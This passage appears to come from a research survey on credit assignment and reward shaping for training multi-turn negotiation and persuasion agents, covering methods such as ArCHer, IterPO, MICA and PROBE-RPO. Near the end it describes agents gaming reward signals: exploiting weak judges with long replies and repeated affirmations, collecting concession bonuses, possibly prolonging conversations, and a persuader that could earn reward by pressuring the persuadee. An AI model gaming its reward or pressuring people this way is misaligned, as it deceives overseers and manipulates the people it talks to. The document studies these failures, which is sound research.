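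Crediting whole conversations is therefore roughly right on average (low bias), but any single estimate may be far off (high variance), and the noise grows with the number of turns. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) argues that this kind of credit works tolerably when a model writes one long answer but becomes uninformative for agents that act over 10 to 100 turns or more. Most negotiations are near the short end of that range, so more precise credit has to improve training enough to justify the extra work. The successful buyer in the previous section wrote at most six messages per conversation and learned from whole-conversation credit alone, though it needed 512 conversations for every update.

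### Going back and trying another reply

The most direct way to judge a message is to return to the moment before the buyer sent it, try something else, and play both versions to the end. The difference in average reward is the effect of the message. Zhang shows that this comparison is unbiased if both versions start from the same state and continue under the same rules.

Doing this at every turn of every branch is impractical. With four alternatives at each of six buyer turns, the tree for one product has 4⁶ = 4,096 complete conversations, and with ten turns it has over a million. Researchers also cannot rely on matching situations to occur by chance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *MICA* that the user's next message depends on what the model has just written, so separate rollouts usually diverge after the first turn.

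A sparser tree takes much less computation. *RTPO* (2026) starts the alternatives at each turn from a shared conversation and runs them to the end, without branching again at every later turn. Three extra replies at each of six turns would add 18 partial conversations, not thousands. *AT²PO* (2026) builds a search tree while the agent works and estimates each turn's value from the results further down its branches. Both methods are for training agents in general, not negotiators specifically.

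Even a perfect replay measures a message's value only given how the agent currently plays. A firm offer may be a good move, but it will look useless if the agent always gives in on the next turn. Replaying also requires returning the counterpart to its earlier state, including any private reasoning, which is possible with a frozen model but not with a person.

### A critic for whole messages

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, avoided replays by training a critic to predict future reward. It estimates two quantities. V(s) is the reward the agent can expect from conversation s onwards. Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect if it sends message a next and then continues as usual. The credit for the message is the difference:

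advantage of message a = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.45 for the bicycle buyer before it reveals its budget, and 0.30 if it does. The disclosure then gets a score of −0.15, even if the seller later accepts 68. A policy-gradient update applies this score to every token in that message, and the buyer's other messages get their own scores.

The critic learns by making its predictions consistent with one another. The target for Q(s, a) is r + γV(s′), where r is any immediate reward, s′ is the conversation after the counterpart has replied, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The target for V(s) is the average Q of the messages the policy would write at that point. A good price at the end raises the predicted value of the turn before it, then the turn before that. Learning from these targets reduces the noise from luck later in the conversation, but it also lets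 an error in the predicted values of the last turns spread to the first ones.

Treating a whole message as one step means the reward has to be passed back through a few messages instead of hundreds of tokens. In Zhou and colleagues' worst-case analysis, a critic that scores individual tokens can have nearly eight times the error of one that scores whole messages when messages are 64 tokens long.

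The ArCHer experiments used guessing games, a text-based detective game and a simulated online shop. In Twenty Questions, where the agent had to find one of 157 hidden words, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, more than 100,000. Better credit assignment doesn't explain all of this difference, because ArCHer also keeps learning from old conversations, whereas PPO discards its data after each round of updates. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, and none involved bargaining.

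### Dividing the score with hindsight

A critic has to judge a message before the outcome is known. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, instead wait until the conversation is over. They have OpenAI's GPT-4o play both sides of a social scenario, then read the full transcript and rate how much each message contributed, from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward for a message = score of the conversation × contribution of the message

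If GPT-4o assigned a contribution of 0.9 to the buyer's opening in conversation A and 0.1 to the disclosure, their rewards would be 0.72 and 0.08. The contributions do not have to add up to one.

The outcome of a conversation is still unknown when the model writes its third message, so Yu and colleagues train a second model, the reward model, to predict these rewards from the conversation so far and the new message. They then use GRPO to train the policy on individual replies, which the reward model scores.

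The scenarios come from Sotopia, a role-playing environment that includes negotiation, persuasion, collaboration and accommodation. Each character has a private goal, and GPT-4o scores how fully the character achieves it, out of 10. Yu and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the score, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 14 difficult scenarios.

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
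| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Every message gets the full score | 5.61 |
| One message gets the full score, the rest get zero | 6.64 |
| Contributions add up to one | 6.74 |
| Each message gets its own contribution | 7.21 |

Only the last method did better than imitation. Adding rewards for building the relationship and seeking knowledge raised the score further, to 7.81. This result depended on hindsight. When GPT-4o rated each message using only the conversation before it, the trained agent scored 6.69, slightly below imitation.

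The method depends on GPT-4o correctly identifying which messages caused the result. Yu and colleagues report correlations above 0.7 between the ratings of different language models, but the models may agree because they make the same mistakes in judging negotiation. Human judges also saw smaller gains than GPT-4o did. They gave the final agent 5.89, the version trained only on the goal 5.80, and an agent from an earlier method 5.41, while GPT-4o gave them 7.81, 7.21 and 6.84. The extra rewards therefore raised the score by 0.09 points with human judges and 0.60 with GPT-4o.

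Training with the combined rewards made the agent score worse at keeping secrets, which matters for a negotiator with a private budget. On the full set of 90 scenarios, reported in the appendix, the score fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61 with the combined rewards. It was −0.06 when training rewarded only the goal. The extra rewards may have taught the agent to be friendly and inquisitive in ways that led it to disclose more.

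### Many turns as a series of single turns

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), use a critic too, but train it on actual results, with no judge and no chain of predictions. They have in mind a company that deploys a chatbot, records a few weeks of conversations and retrains it before the next release. Their method, IterPO, repeats this cycle:

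1. The current policy holds a batch of complete conversations.
2. Each of its messages gets a return, which is the final reward discounted by the number of its turns remaining. With a discount of 0.9 and a final reward of 0.8, the last message gets 0.8, the one before it 0.72 and the one before that 0.648.
3. A critic learns to predict the return from the conversation so far and the message. This is Q(s, a) again.
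4. The policy writes eight alternative replies at points taken from the recorded conversations. The critic scores them, and ordinary GRPO reinforces the better ones.

The last step needs no counterpart, because the critic's prediction replaces the rest of the conversation. The disclosure in conversation A still gets a misleadingly high return, but fitting one critic to the whole batch corrects for this. If buyers who reveal their budgets generally do worse, the critic predicts a lower return for the disclosure than for other replies at the same point.

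A theorem justifies treating the turns separately. Let Q be the expected return after a reply if the old policy handles all later turns. If the new policy's replies have at least as high an expected Q as the old policy's in every situation, then using the new policy for one turn and switching back cannot lower the expected return. The same holds for using it for two turns, three turns, and so on, up to the whole conversation.

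This holds only if the critic is accurate. If its predictions are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by as much as 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε at a discount of 0.9. With an error of 0.02, the expected return could fall by 0.4, which is more than the untrained model earned on some of the tasks below. Experiments are therefore needed to show that the method works, though the theorem explains why it can.

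Jiang and colleagues tested it on six negotiation tasks, with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on both sides and four rounds of 400 conversations. The table gives the average discounted return on new scenarios. "Final turn only" is the same method with the discount factor set to zero, so only a message followed immediately by a reward gets credit.

| Task | Before training | PPO | ArCHer | Final turn only | IterPO |
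|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project agreement | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

IterPO had the highest return on five of the six tasks, even counting three baselines not shown here. The comparison with the final-turn version is the most useful for judging credit assignment. On Craigslist, where the parties discuss only a price, crediting earlier turns added 0.01. It added 0.12 in Deal or No Deal and 0.07 in the job negotiation, both of which leave room for logrolling. In both tasks, the trained agents also revealed their private values less often and made more use of what the counterpart had told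 them, which is the kind of behavior agents learn slowly when credit goes to the whole conversation.

Some of the gains reflect easier tasks. The Craigslist seller has no reservation price, so any sale earns more than no sale, and much of the improvement could come from closing more deals sooner. In the project negotiation, the first option on every issue is best for both parties, although the agents' instructions suggest that their interests conflict. A policy could do well there by always proposing the first options. The discount also rewards speed, and by the fourth round conversations in most tasks averaged only three to five turns. However, Jiang and colleagues report that final rewards before discounting rose on all six tasks, so the agents were not merely finishing sooner.

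PPO and ArCHer were at some disadvantage. PPO normally collects new conversations as it learns, but here it had to learn from fixed batches. The version of ArCHer used was designed for recorded data.

IterPO's critic also resembles the worst method in the Sotopia table, which gives every message the full score and trains a model to predict it. The only difference in the calculation is that IterPO discounts the score. One possible reason for the different results is that Yu and colleagues trained their reward model on GPT-4o's conversations, whereas Jiang and colleagues refit their critic to the learner's own conversations in every round. A critic is most reliable for the kinds of replies it has seen, and the learner may write very differently from GPT-4o. Neither paper tests this explanation.

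For this method to work, the starting model has to reach enough agreements for the critic to learn what leads to them, which a negotiating model may not do. If nearly every conversation ends in deadlock, Jiang and colleagues recommend better prompts or some imitation training first.

### Feedback before the conversation ends

Credit assignment is easier when something measurable happens at each turn. In emotional support, a simulated user's state can improve or worsen after every reply, and Zhang and colleagues use these changes in MICA. A judge model tracks the user's unmet needs on three scales, and φ is the distance from having all of them met. The immediate reward for a turn is how much it reduces that distance:

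r(t) = φ(t − 1) − φ(t)

Suppose the distance goes from 10 to 8, then up to 9, then down to 4. The immediate rewards are 2, −1 and 5. The second reply made the user feel worse, but it may have been a painful question that made the third reply possible. MICA therefore also calculates a return for each turn by adding the rewards from that turn to the end. Without the small discount, the returns are 6, 4 and 5, so the second reply looks fairly good.

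Neither figure is right in every case, so MICA averages them:

advantage = ½ × (return, compared with other rollouts at the same turn number) + ½ × (immediate reward, compared with all turns in the group)

Both comparisons use GRPO's formula. Returns are compared only at the same turn number because they change systematically over a conversation. This avoids building a tree, but it assumes that the fourth turns of different conversations are comparable, even though one user may be nearly content by then and another in distress.

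On a benchmark of long support conversations, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 13.3 before training, 33.7 after training with GRPO and 41.5 with MICA. A Qwen2.5 model of similar size scored 15.7 before training, 28.2 with GRPO and 58.2 with MICA. GRPO received the sum of the same turn-by-turn rewards that MICA used, so the difference comes from how the methods allocated them. *EIBench* (2026) similarly assigns credit using a simulator's updates to the user's emotional state.

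Price bargaining lacks this steady feedback. If the only reward is the final share of the surplus, every turn in a conversation has the same undiscounted return, and the first half of MICA's formula becomes almost the same as GRPO. The second half gives little credit to any turn except the last. Persuasion may suit MICA better, since researchers can measure a simulated persuadee's beliefs at every turn, as Liu and colleagues do (see the next section).

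Zhao and colleagues take their feedback from the user's next reply. In their customer-service tasks, the simulated user privately labels each of its own messages. Confirming, closing the conversation or supplying requested information counts as +1, a vague reply as 0, and a challenge, a request for clarification or a change of mind as −1. The agent never sees the labels. After the conversation, the software assigns each one to whatever the agent did just before it, and compares it with the labels at the same point in other rollouts. This gives a second advantage to add to the usual one:

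advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × reaction advantage

This can provide a signal even when every rollout ends in deadlock, because reactions can still differ. It needs no critic and no extra conversations.

Across nine sets of tasks, the average success rate rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Most of the gain came from telecom support, where users carry out instructions on their own phones and report whether they worked. Without the two telecom sets, the larger model's average rose only from 43.7% to 44.0%. In a test with the smaller model, assigning each reaction to the wrong turn, or randomizing whether it was good or bad, made performance slightly worse than training on outcomes alone. This supports the idea that the timing and content of the reactions matter.

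Using the same labels in a negotiation could be harmful. A seller who accepts an offer at once would give the buyer +1, although the buyer probably offered too much. A low opening offer would provoke a challenge and get −1, even though low openings helped the buyer win most of the surplus in the previous section. Revealing the budget might please the seller more than any other message. The outcome advantage would counteract these labels, but the seller's reactions would still be a biased guide to which messages led to the outcome.

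### Choosing between noise and bias

| Source of credit | Extra cost | Main risk of bias | Variance | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score for every turn | None | Small | High | Price bargaining |
| Replays from each turn | Many more conversations | Imperfectly restored state | Lower with more replays | General agent tasks |
| ArCHer's critic | Training several predictors | Errors passed back from later turns | Low | Games and shopping, later negotiation |
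| Score divided with hindsight | A judge for every transcript, plus a reward model | The judge's idea of a good message | Low | Social role-play, including negotiation and persuasion |
| IterPO's critic | A new critic each round | Replies unlike those in the data | Noisy returns, smoothed by the critic | Negotiation |
| MICA's mixed credit | A judge for every turn | Unlike situations at the same turn number | Moderate | Emotional support |
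| The user's next reply | Labels from the simulator | A pleased user is not a good result | Moderate | Customer service |

The entries on variance are based on how each method works, because no experiment has measured all of them on the same task. Computing time is also hard to compare. IterPO took about 3 hours on two GPUs for the Craigslist task and 22 to 27 hours for Deal or No Deal, the camping task and the job offer, but plain GRPO might have needed most of that time too.

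More conversations reduce noise, but they don't correct a biased judge or critic, and a policy that trains against one for long enough may learn to exploit its errors. The small gain on Craigslist suggests that the simplest method is often good enough for haggling over a single price in a few turns. Finer credit assignment is more likely to help when a negotiation covers several terms and an early question can improve the result much later.

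Zhang recommends checking judges and critics against real continuations, which takes fairly little compute when the counterpart is a frozen model. A researcher could pick 100 turns, take two possible replies at each, and continue the conversation to the end 20 times from each reply. That makes 4,000 partial conversations, about as many as the buyer in the previous section used for eight updates. If the critic often gives a higher score to the reply that leads to worse deals, its credit is misleading, even if training looks stable.

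## When do intermediate rewards help, and when do they mislead?

Adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping. Rewards during a conversation can speed up learning, but the agent may start to pursue them instead of the final result. For example, a bicycle buyer that earns a bonus for every concession could learn to collect concessions instead of getting a low price. A theorem from 1999 describes a form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged, but the most successful persuasion training with intermediate rewards does not follow that form.

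### A bonus that cancels out

The theorem comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a guess at how promising that state is. Each step from s to the next state s′ then earns a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Take the bicycle buyer with a limit of 100, facing a seller with a limit of 60. Let the potential be the share of the surplus that the buyer would win by accepting the seller's current price. The seller starts at 96, which makes the potential 0.1. With no discount (γ = 1), a three-turn conversation might go like this:

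| Buyer's turn | Seller's price afterwards | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 76 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

The total is (0.4 − 0.1) + (0.3 − 0.4) + (0.6 − 0.3). The middle values cancel, leaving 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, the final potential minus the starting one. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that, in general, the discounted bonuses over N turns add up to γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state).

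The starting potential is the same for every conversation that begins this way, so it cannot favour one policy over another, but the final potential can because the agent's choices determine where the conversation ends. Grześ gives an example with two endings. One earns a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With almost any discount, the bonus makes the ending with no reward look better.

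The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a conversation stops, including when it runs out of turns. The third bonus in the table then becomes 0 − 0.3, and the total is −0.1 whatever the buyer does. Every policy's expected score changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Leaving out the last bonus would not work, because the total would depend on the potential one turn before the end.

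Under basic GRPO, a bonus with a fixed total has no effect, because every rollout in the group gets the same constant, which disappears when the mean is subtracted. The bonus matters only if each turn gets its own credit. With no discount, the bonuses from any turn to the end add up to the negative of the potential before that turn. If the buyer accepts 76, for a reward of 0.6, its first message gets 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and its third gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, because the price had already fallen by then. The potential therefore acts as a baseline, like a critic's estimate of future reward. A good estimate reduces noise and a poor one adds to it, but neither changes which policy is best.

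Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential. In current systems, however, the guidance often changes during training. Grześ notes that learning is also possible with a changing potential under fairly mild conditions.

### Paying for every concession

Suppose the trainer gives the buyer a reward of 0.1 each time the seller lowers its price. The seller starts at 100 in each of these conversations.

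| Conversation | Share of surplus | Concession bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut of 20, deal at 80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Five cuts of 2, deal at 90 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Eight cuts of 1, no deal | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Training would favour the conversation with no deal. If the seller sometimes raises its price again, the buyer can also be rewarded repeatedly for winning back the same concession. A potential-based reward prevents this because a price rise subtracts as much reward as the matching cut added.

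Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem (2016) describe an old example of this mistake. A simulated cyclist received a reward for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Rewarding length directly can also make training unstable. *FrameThinker* (2025), a project on reasoning about long videos, tried a bonus of 0.2 for every turn. The average number of turns rose to more than three, then collapsed around update 270. A version that gave the bonus only under certain conditions collapsed sooner.

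### A persuadee that can be measured

Persuasion has no price from which to build a potential, so Liu and colleagues measure the state of mind of a simulated persuadee. (This is the group that wrote *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, not the one that trained the buyer in the price experiment.) Their simulator, PersuArena, tests persuaders on 120 scenarios in areas such as health care, finance and work. The persuadee is a frozen Qwen3-14B model with a hidden profile that includes one of four types of resistance:

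- An entrenched belief, which calls for evidence.
- A threat to identity, where the persuadee needs a way to change position without losing face.
- Resistance to pressure, however good the argument.
- Ambivalence, where competing motives keep the persuadee from deciding.

In one scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince the head of critical care to replace a sepsis protocol he helped pioneer. He reacts badly to any hint of an administrative motive, and he is hiding two complications linked to the protocol. Her strongest real argument, an upcoming accreditation review, is the one most likely to provoke him. She knows none of this at the start and has to find it out by talking to him.

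PersuArena instructs the persuadee to keep a concern open until the persuader resolves it, and to end the conversation if the persuader keeps repeating itself or applies pressure without offering anything new. Each conversation ends in full acceptance, conditional acceptance (one outside fact remains to be checked), rejection or no decision. PersuArena keeps no running score for trust or irritation, so the persuadee's reactions depend on how well the model follows its instructions.

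The training method is called PROBE-RPO, short for Process Rewards via Online Belief Elicitation for Relative Policy Optimization. After each reply from the persuadee, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds a yes/no question. There are three questions, each with its own copy:

- Has the persuader understood what worries me?
- Is the persuader persuasive?
- Am I more open to the proposal than before?

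The software reads the probabilities that the persuadee model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and then discards the copy. The score for a question is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and the persuadee's belief B is the average of the three scores, from −1 to +1. The reward for a turn is half the change in belief:

belief reward = (B after the turn − B before the turn) ÷ 2

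If the reward had been based on the level of belief, the persuader would have received reward for talking to someone who already agreed. In this example from the paper, a lab manager asks a senior scientist to register and replicate a result before submitting it for publication. The scientist resists any kind of pressure.

| Turn | Persuader's move | Understood | Persuasive | More open | Belief reward |
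|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what is behind the concern | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Presents the checks as a matter of credibility | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.96 | +0.010 |
| 3 | Offers a specific 30-day plan | +0.99 | −0.64 | +1.00 | +0.716 |
| 4 | Leaves the terms to the scientist | +0.91 | +0.91 | +1.00 | +0.242 |
| 5 | Calls it a shared choice, and the scientist accepts | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.032 |

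The rewards add up to 1.000, half the distance from −1 to +1. More turns would not have increased the total.

A persuader could still win the persuadee over without ever asking for a decision, so there is also a reward at the end: +3 for full acceptance, +1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. A judge model adds between −2 and +2 for good strategy. The complete reward is

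reward = decision + strategy score + λ × sum of belief rewards

where λ sets the weight of the belief rewards, normally 0.5. The method compares the decision and strategy score across four attempts at the same scenario, as in GRPO, and gives every turn the same credit for them. Each turn also gets credit for the belief rewards from that point on.

### More decisions, slightly more rejections

Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The selected version had trained for 60 updates, or 3,840 conversations. The table shows how the 120 test conversations ended.

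| Persuader | Full acceptance | Conditional | No decision | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, untrained for this task | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| Decision reward only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Decision and strategy score | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Belief rewards only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| PROBE-RPO, all three | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |

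Adding belief rewards raised full acceptance from 35.8% to 52.5%, mostly by turning undecided conversations into agreements, but rejections also rose. With belief rewards alone, the persuader often reached conditional acceptance but had little reason to ask for a commitment.

Belief rewards seem to help mainly by distinguishing between attempts with the same outcome. Without them, all four attempts got the same final reward in 21% of groups. With λ at 0.5, this happened in 10.3% of groups, and the belief rewards still provided a signal in 83% of those.

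This benefit depends on breaking the theorem's condition that the final potential is zero. The final belief is not set to zero, so among conversations that end without a decision, training favours those that leave the persuadee more receptive. If it were, the bonuses would act only as a baseline and could not, on average, favour one of these conversations over another. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also breaks this condition, deliberately giving up the guarantee in the hope of faster learning.

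The size of the gain is uncertain because each setting had one training run, and the figures come from each run's best version on the same 120 scenarios. In the run without belief rewards, acceptance rose from 21.7% at update 60 to 35.8% at update 80. That run continued to about update 180, but the paper reports no test of a later version, so outcome rewards might have closed some of the gap with more training.

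### Why more feedback made it worse

Liu and colleagues repeated the training without belief rewards and with belief rewards at twice their usual weight. Below, "convinced" conversations are those with a final belief above 0.5.

| λ | Full acceptance, best version | Full acceptance at update 60 | Final belief, best version | Convinced conversations that ended in full acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
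| 0 | 35.8% | 21.7% | +0.56 | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 52.5% | +0.67 | 67.0% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 25.0% | +0.67 | 38.5% |

With the higher weight, the persuader changed the persuadee's belief just as much but reached far fewer agreements. The belief rewards are nearly the same for full and conditional acceptance, since a persuadee that accepts on one condition is already almost convinced. With λ at 0.5, the belief rewards added an average of 0.479 to the reward for full acceptance and 0.461 for conditional acceptance, while the decision reward differs by 2 between these outcomes.

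That difference of 2 might seem large enough to keep the agent on course, but a hypothetical choice between two policies shows how the best one can change. A bold policy wins full acceptance 52% of the time, with a final belief of 1, and otherwise gets no decision, with a belief of 0. A cautious policy always gets conditional acceptance, with a belief of 0.9. Both start from a belief of −1. Leaving out the strategy score, their average rewards are:

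| Policy | Decision reward | Sum of belief rewards | Total with λ = 0.5 | Total with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1.08 | 0.76 | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Cautious | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.475 | 1.95 |

The bold policy is better on decisions alone, but either weight makes the cautious one better overall.

The advantage calculation also gives the belief rewards more weight than λ alone would. It divides the outcome part by the group's standard deviation but leaves the belief part undivided, which roughly triples the effective λ. With λ at 1, the belief rewards varied about 9% as much as the outcome rewards within a group but made up about 27% of the size of the advantage.

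The two rewards also favour different messages. Across 5,108 messages, spelling out who would do what and by when was most strongly associated with acceptance but had the lowest belief reward. Open questions about the persuadee's concerns had the highest belief reward but no significant association with acceptance. These are correlations, and timing may explain some of them. A detailed plan often comes after the persuadee has become more favourable to the idea, when their belief has less room to increase.

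The researchers also could not have found the right weight from the training results. Acceptance during training peaked at 58% with λ at 1 and 52% with λ at 0.5, but the run with λ at 0.5 did better in the tests. Between updates 60 and 80, the run with λ at 1 improved in training while its test acceptance fell from 25.0% to 17.5%.

### What the three questions leave out

None of the questions asks whether the persuadee feels pressured. A persuader that wears the persuadee down could earn the same belief reward as one that offers good reasons, as long as the answers move towards "yes". The persuadee's instructions discourage pressure, but only the kind the model recognizes. Liu and colleagues give a formula that subtracts the score of a question about pressure, but did not use it in any experiment. A later section covers penalties for deception.

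All the persuadees were language models, and no person has judged the trained persuader. It won full acceptance in 75% of conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5, neither of which was used in training, so it had learned more than how to persuade one particular model. These tests cannot show whether answers about a simulated state of mind correspond to a human listener's state of mind.

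The paper presents the questions as an alternative that uses fewer computing resources than a judge that scores every turn. It reports that the questions took about as long as a judge of the same size, 0.31 seconds a turn. The saving is in memory, because the persuadee model is already loaded.

### Scoring the message itself

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) scores each message instead of the listener's reaction. A reward model writes two to four pass/fail criteria for each of six qualities: progress towards the goal, strategy, handling of the relationship, consistency with the character, coherence, and general quality. A message's score for a quality is the share of criteria it passes. The reward model also sets how much each quality counts at that point in the conversation. Early messages should build rapport, middle ones should pursue the goal, and late ones should reach a close without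 damaging the relationship.

The agent receives 0.3 times the weighted score at every turn and a reward for the outcome at the end. A critic then assigns credit to each message.

Goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four sets of social scenarios and four trained models. The following results are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model talking to GPT-5.5.

| Training | Goal achieved |
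|---|---|
| None | 52.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 53.2% |
| Per-turn scores, equal weights | 58.7% |
| Per-turn scores, hand-written weights for each stage | 60.4% |
| Per-turn scores, best constant weights | 60.9% |
| Per-turn scores, weights chosen at each turn | 63.3% |

Per-turn scores clearly helped in this setting. The evidence for the theory of stages is weaker, because a hand-written schedule that shifted weight from rapport to goals did slightly worse than constant weights. Letting the reward model choose the weights scored 2.4 points higher than the best constant weights, but that gain could come from adapting to the situation rather than from following the stages.

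These rewards do not cancel out because every score is zero or higher, so each additional turn can add to the total, as with the bonus for concessions. Suppose success is worth 1 and every message passes 80% of its criteria. With SocialRL's discount of 0.95, an agent that succeeds in three turns receives about 1.59, while one that fails after ten turns receives about 1.93. The criteria can penalize stalling, which may limit the problem. The reported comparisons cover goals and relationships, not conversation length, so we can't tell from them whether training led agents to prolong their conversations.

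### The case against per-turn rewards

A per-turn reward shapes how the agent negotiates as well as what it tries to achieve. If the designer is wrong about what works, the agent will either learn the wrong tactics or have to learn better ones despite the reward. The price-haggling buyer opened with an offer of $10 for a $70 cologne, which was profitable even though it was a poor way to build rapport. A reward for early warmth might have trained the buyer not to open this way.

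In PROBE-RPO, the persuader is instructed to ask about concerns before arguing and to switch approach after resistance. The judge rewards the same habits, and the persuadee is instructed to penalize repetition. Liu and colleagues say the trained model learned to ask first and propose later "without any explicit instruction about conversational phasing". But its prompt contains the heading "Diagnose first", and they acknowledge in the appendix that success partly measures how well a system follows this advice. The experiment shows that belief rewards help a model carry out a strategy it has been given, but doesn't show that they help it discover a good one.

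Agents can also learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small judge model produced long replies, repeated affirmations and unnecessary questions. When the researchers added a reward based on length, the models found other ways to raise their scores. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. Judging replies in the context of a longer conversation does not solve the problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) averaged a reward model's scores over all the agent's replies and found that the agent exploited the same weaknesses as in single-turn training.

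One alternative is to reward only the final result, as *One Model, All Roles* (2026) does when training models to talk to one another. The agent can then find a strategy that its designers did not expect. But the score for the final result can also reflect the designers' assumptions. In one SocialRL scenario, Ethan has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. When the untrained model plays Ethan, Benjamin offers to limit his own turns to one minute, and Ethan agrees. The judge gives Ethan a goal score of 0 because the solution was not his. The trained Ethan gets 1 for proposing a timer, although Benjamin had just suggested using one if he stalled. In both conversations, Benjamin agrees to a time limit and the relationship improves by the same amount.

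A designer can also reward an agent for learning about the other party, which is less prescriptive than rewarding good style. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) has a frozen model guess the user's type after every exchange, and rewards the agent when the probability of the correct type rises. A similar reward could encourage a negotiator to find out which terms matter to its counterpart, without specifying which questions to ask. But it would reward gathering information even when that isn't worth the time, and an agent that kept investigating after it knew enough to propose a good trade would have less time to reach a deal.

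The argument for per-turn rewards is strongest when the final result can take only a few values, because different attempts at the same scenario can then tie. A conversation in PersuArena ends in one of four decisions, and the judge in the SocialRL example marks the goal as either achieved or not. In both projects, the best results came from adding per-turn rewards to the outcome reward. Ties are less common when the result is a price, and the buyer in the earlier experiment learned to bargain well with its share of the surplus as the only reward. A trainer who adds per-turn rewards can choose their weight based on final results in separate validation scenarios, then compare the agent with one trained for just as long on the outcome reward alone.

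## How do agents plan several turns ahead?

A persuader may ask a question now and not need the answer until three turns later. To plan like this, an agent has to choose each message partly for what it makes possible afterwards. Researchers have built agents that do this in three ways. In the first, a separate module picks a strategy and another part of the system writes the message. In the second, the agent simulates the rest of the conversation before each message, or uses a critic to predict it. In the third, a single trained model chooses the strategy and writes the message, reasoning privately before it writes.

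A single trained model can behave as if it plans ahead, even though it has no visible planner. The buyer rewarded for its share of the surplus learned to open with very low offers, and PROBE-RPO's persuader asks about concerns before it proposes anything. Both habits help only in later turns. However, a model can repeat a sequence that earned high rewards in training without predicting anyone's reply. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is predicting replies, but separate planners are easier to examine.

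### Choosing a move before wording it

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, built a negotiator that decides what to do before it decides how to say it. They wanted to avoid the damage that reinforcement learning had done to the language of Lewis and colleagues' agents. Their system has three parts:

- A parser uses keyword rules to turn each message into a short code, so that "How about 150?" becomes propose(150).
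- A manager, which is a small neural network, reads the codes so far and chooses the next one, such as a counter-offer of 225.
- A generator finds a sentence that a person wrote in a similar situation and inserts the new price.

Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, which chooses from fewer than ten types of move and a range of prices. People wrote the sentences the agent uses, so training cannot turn its language into gibberish.

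He He and colleagues collected 6,682 dialogues in which online workers haggled over items from real Craigslist ads. They trained the modular agent and a conventional network that writes word by word, using the same rewards for both. People chatted with the agents and rated how human they seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. An agent's utility is 1 if it gets its target price and 0 at the midpoint between the two sides' targets.

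| Agent | Human-likeness | Utility | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Modular, imitation | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Modular, hand-written pricing rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Word by word, reinforcement learning | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Modular, reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |

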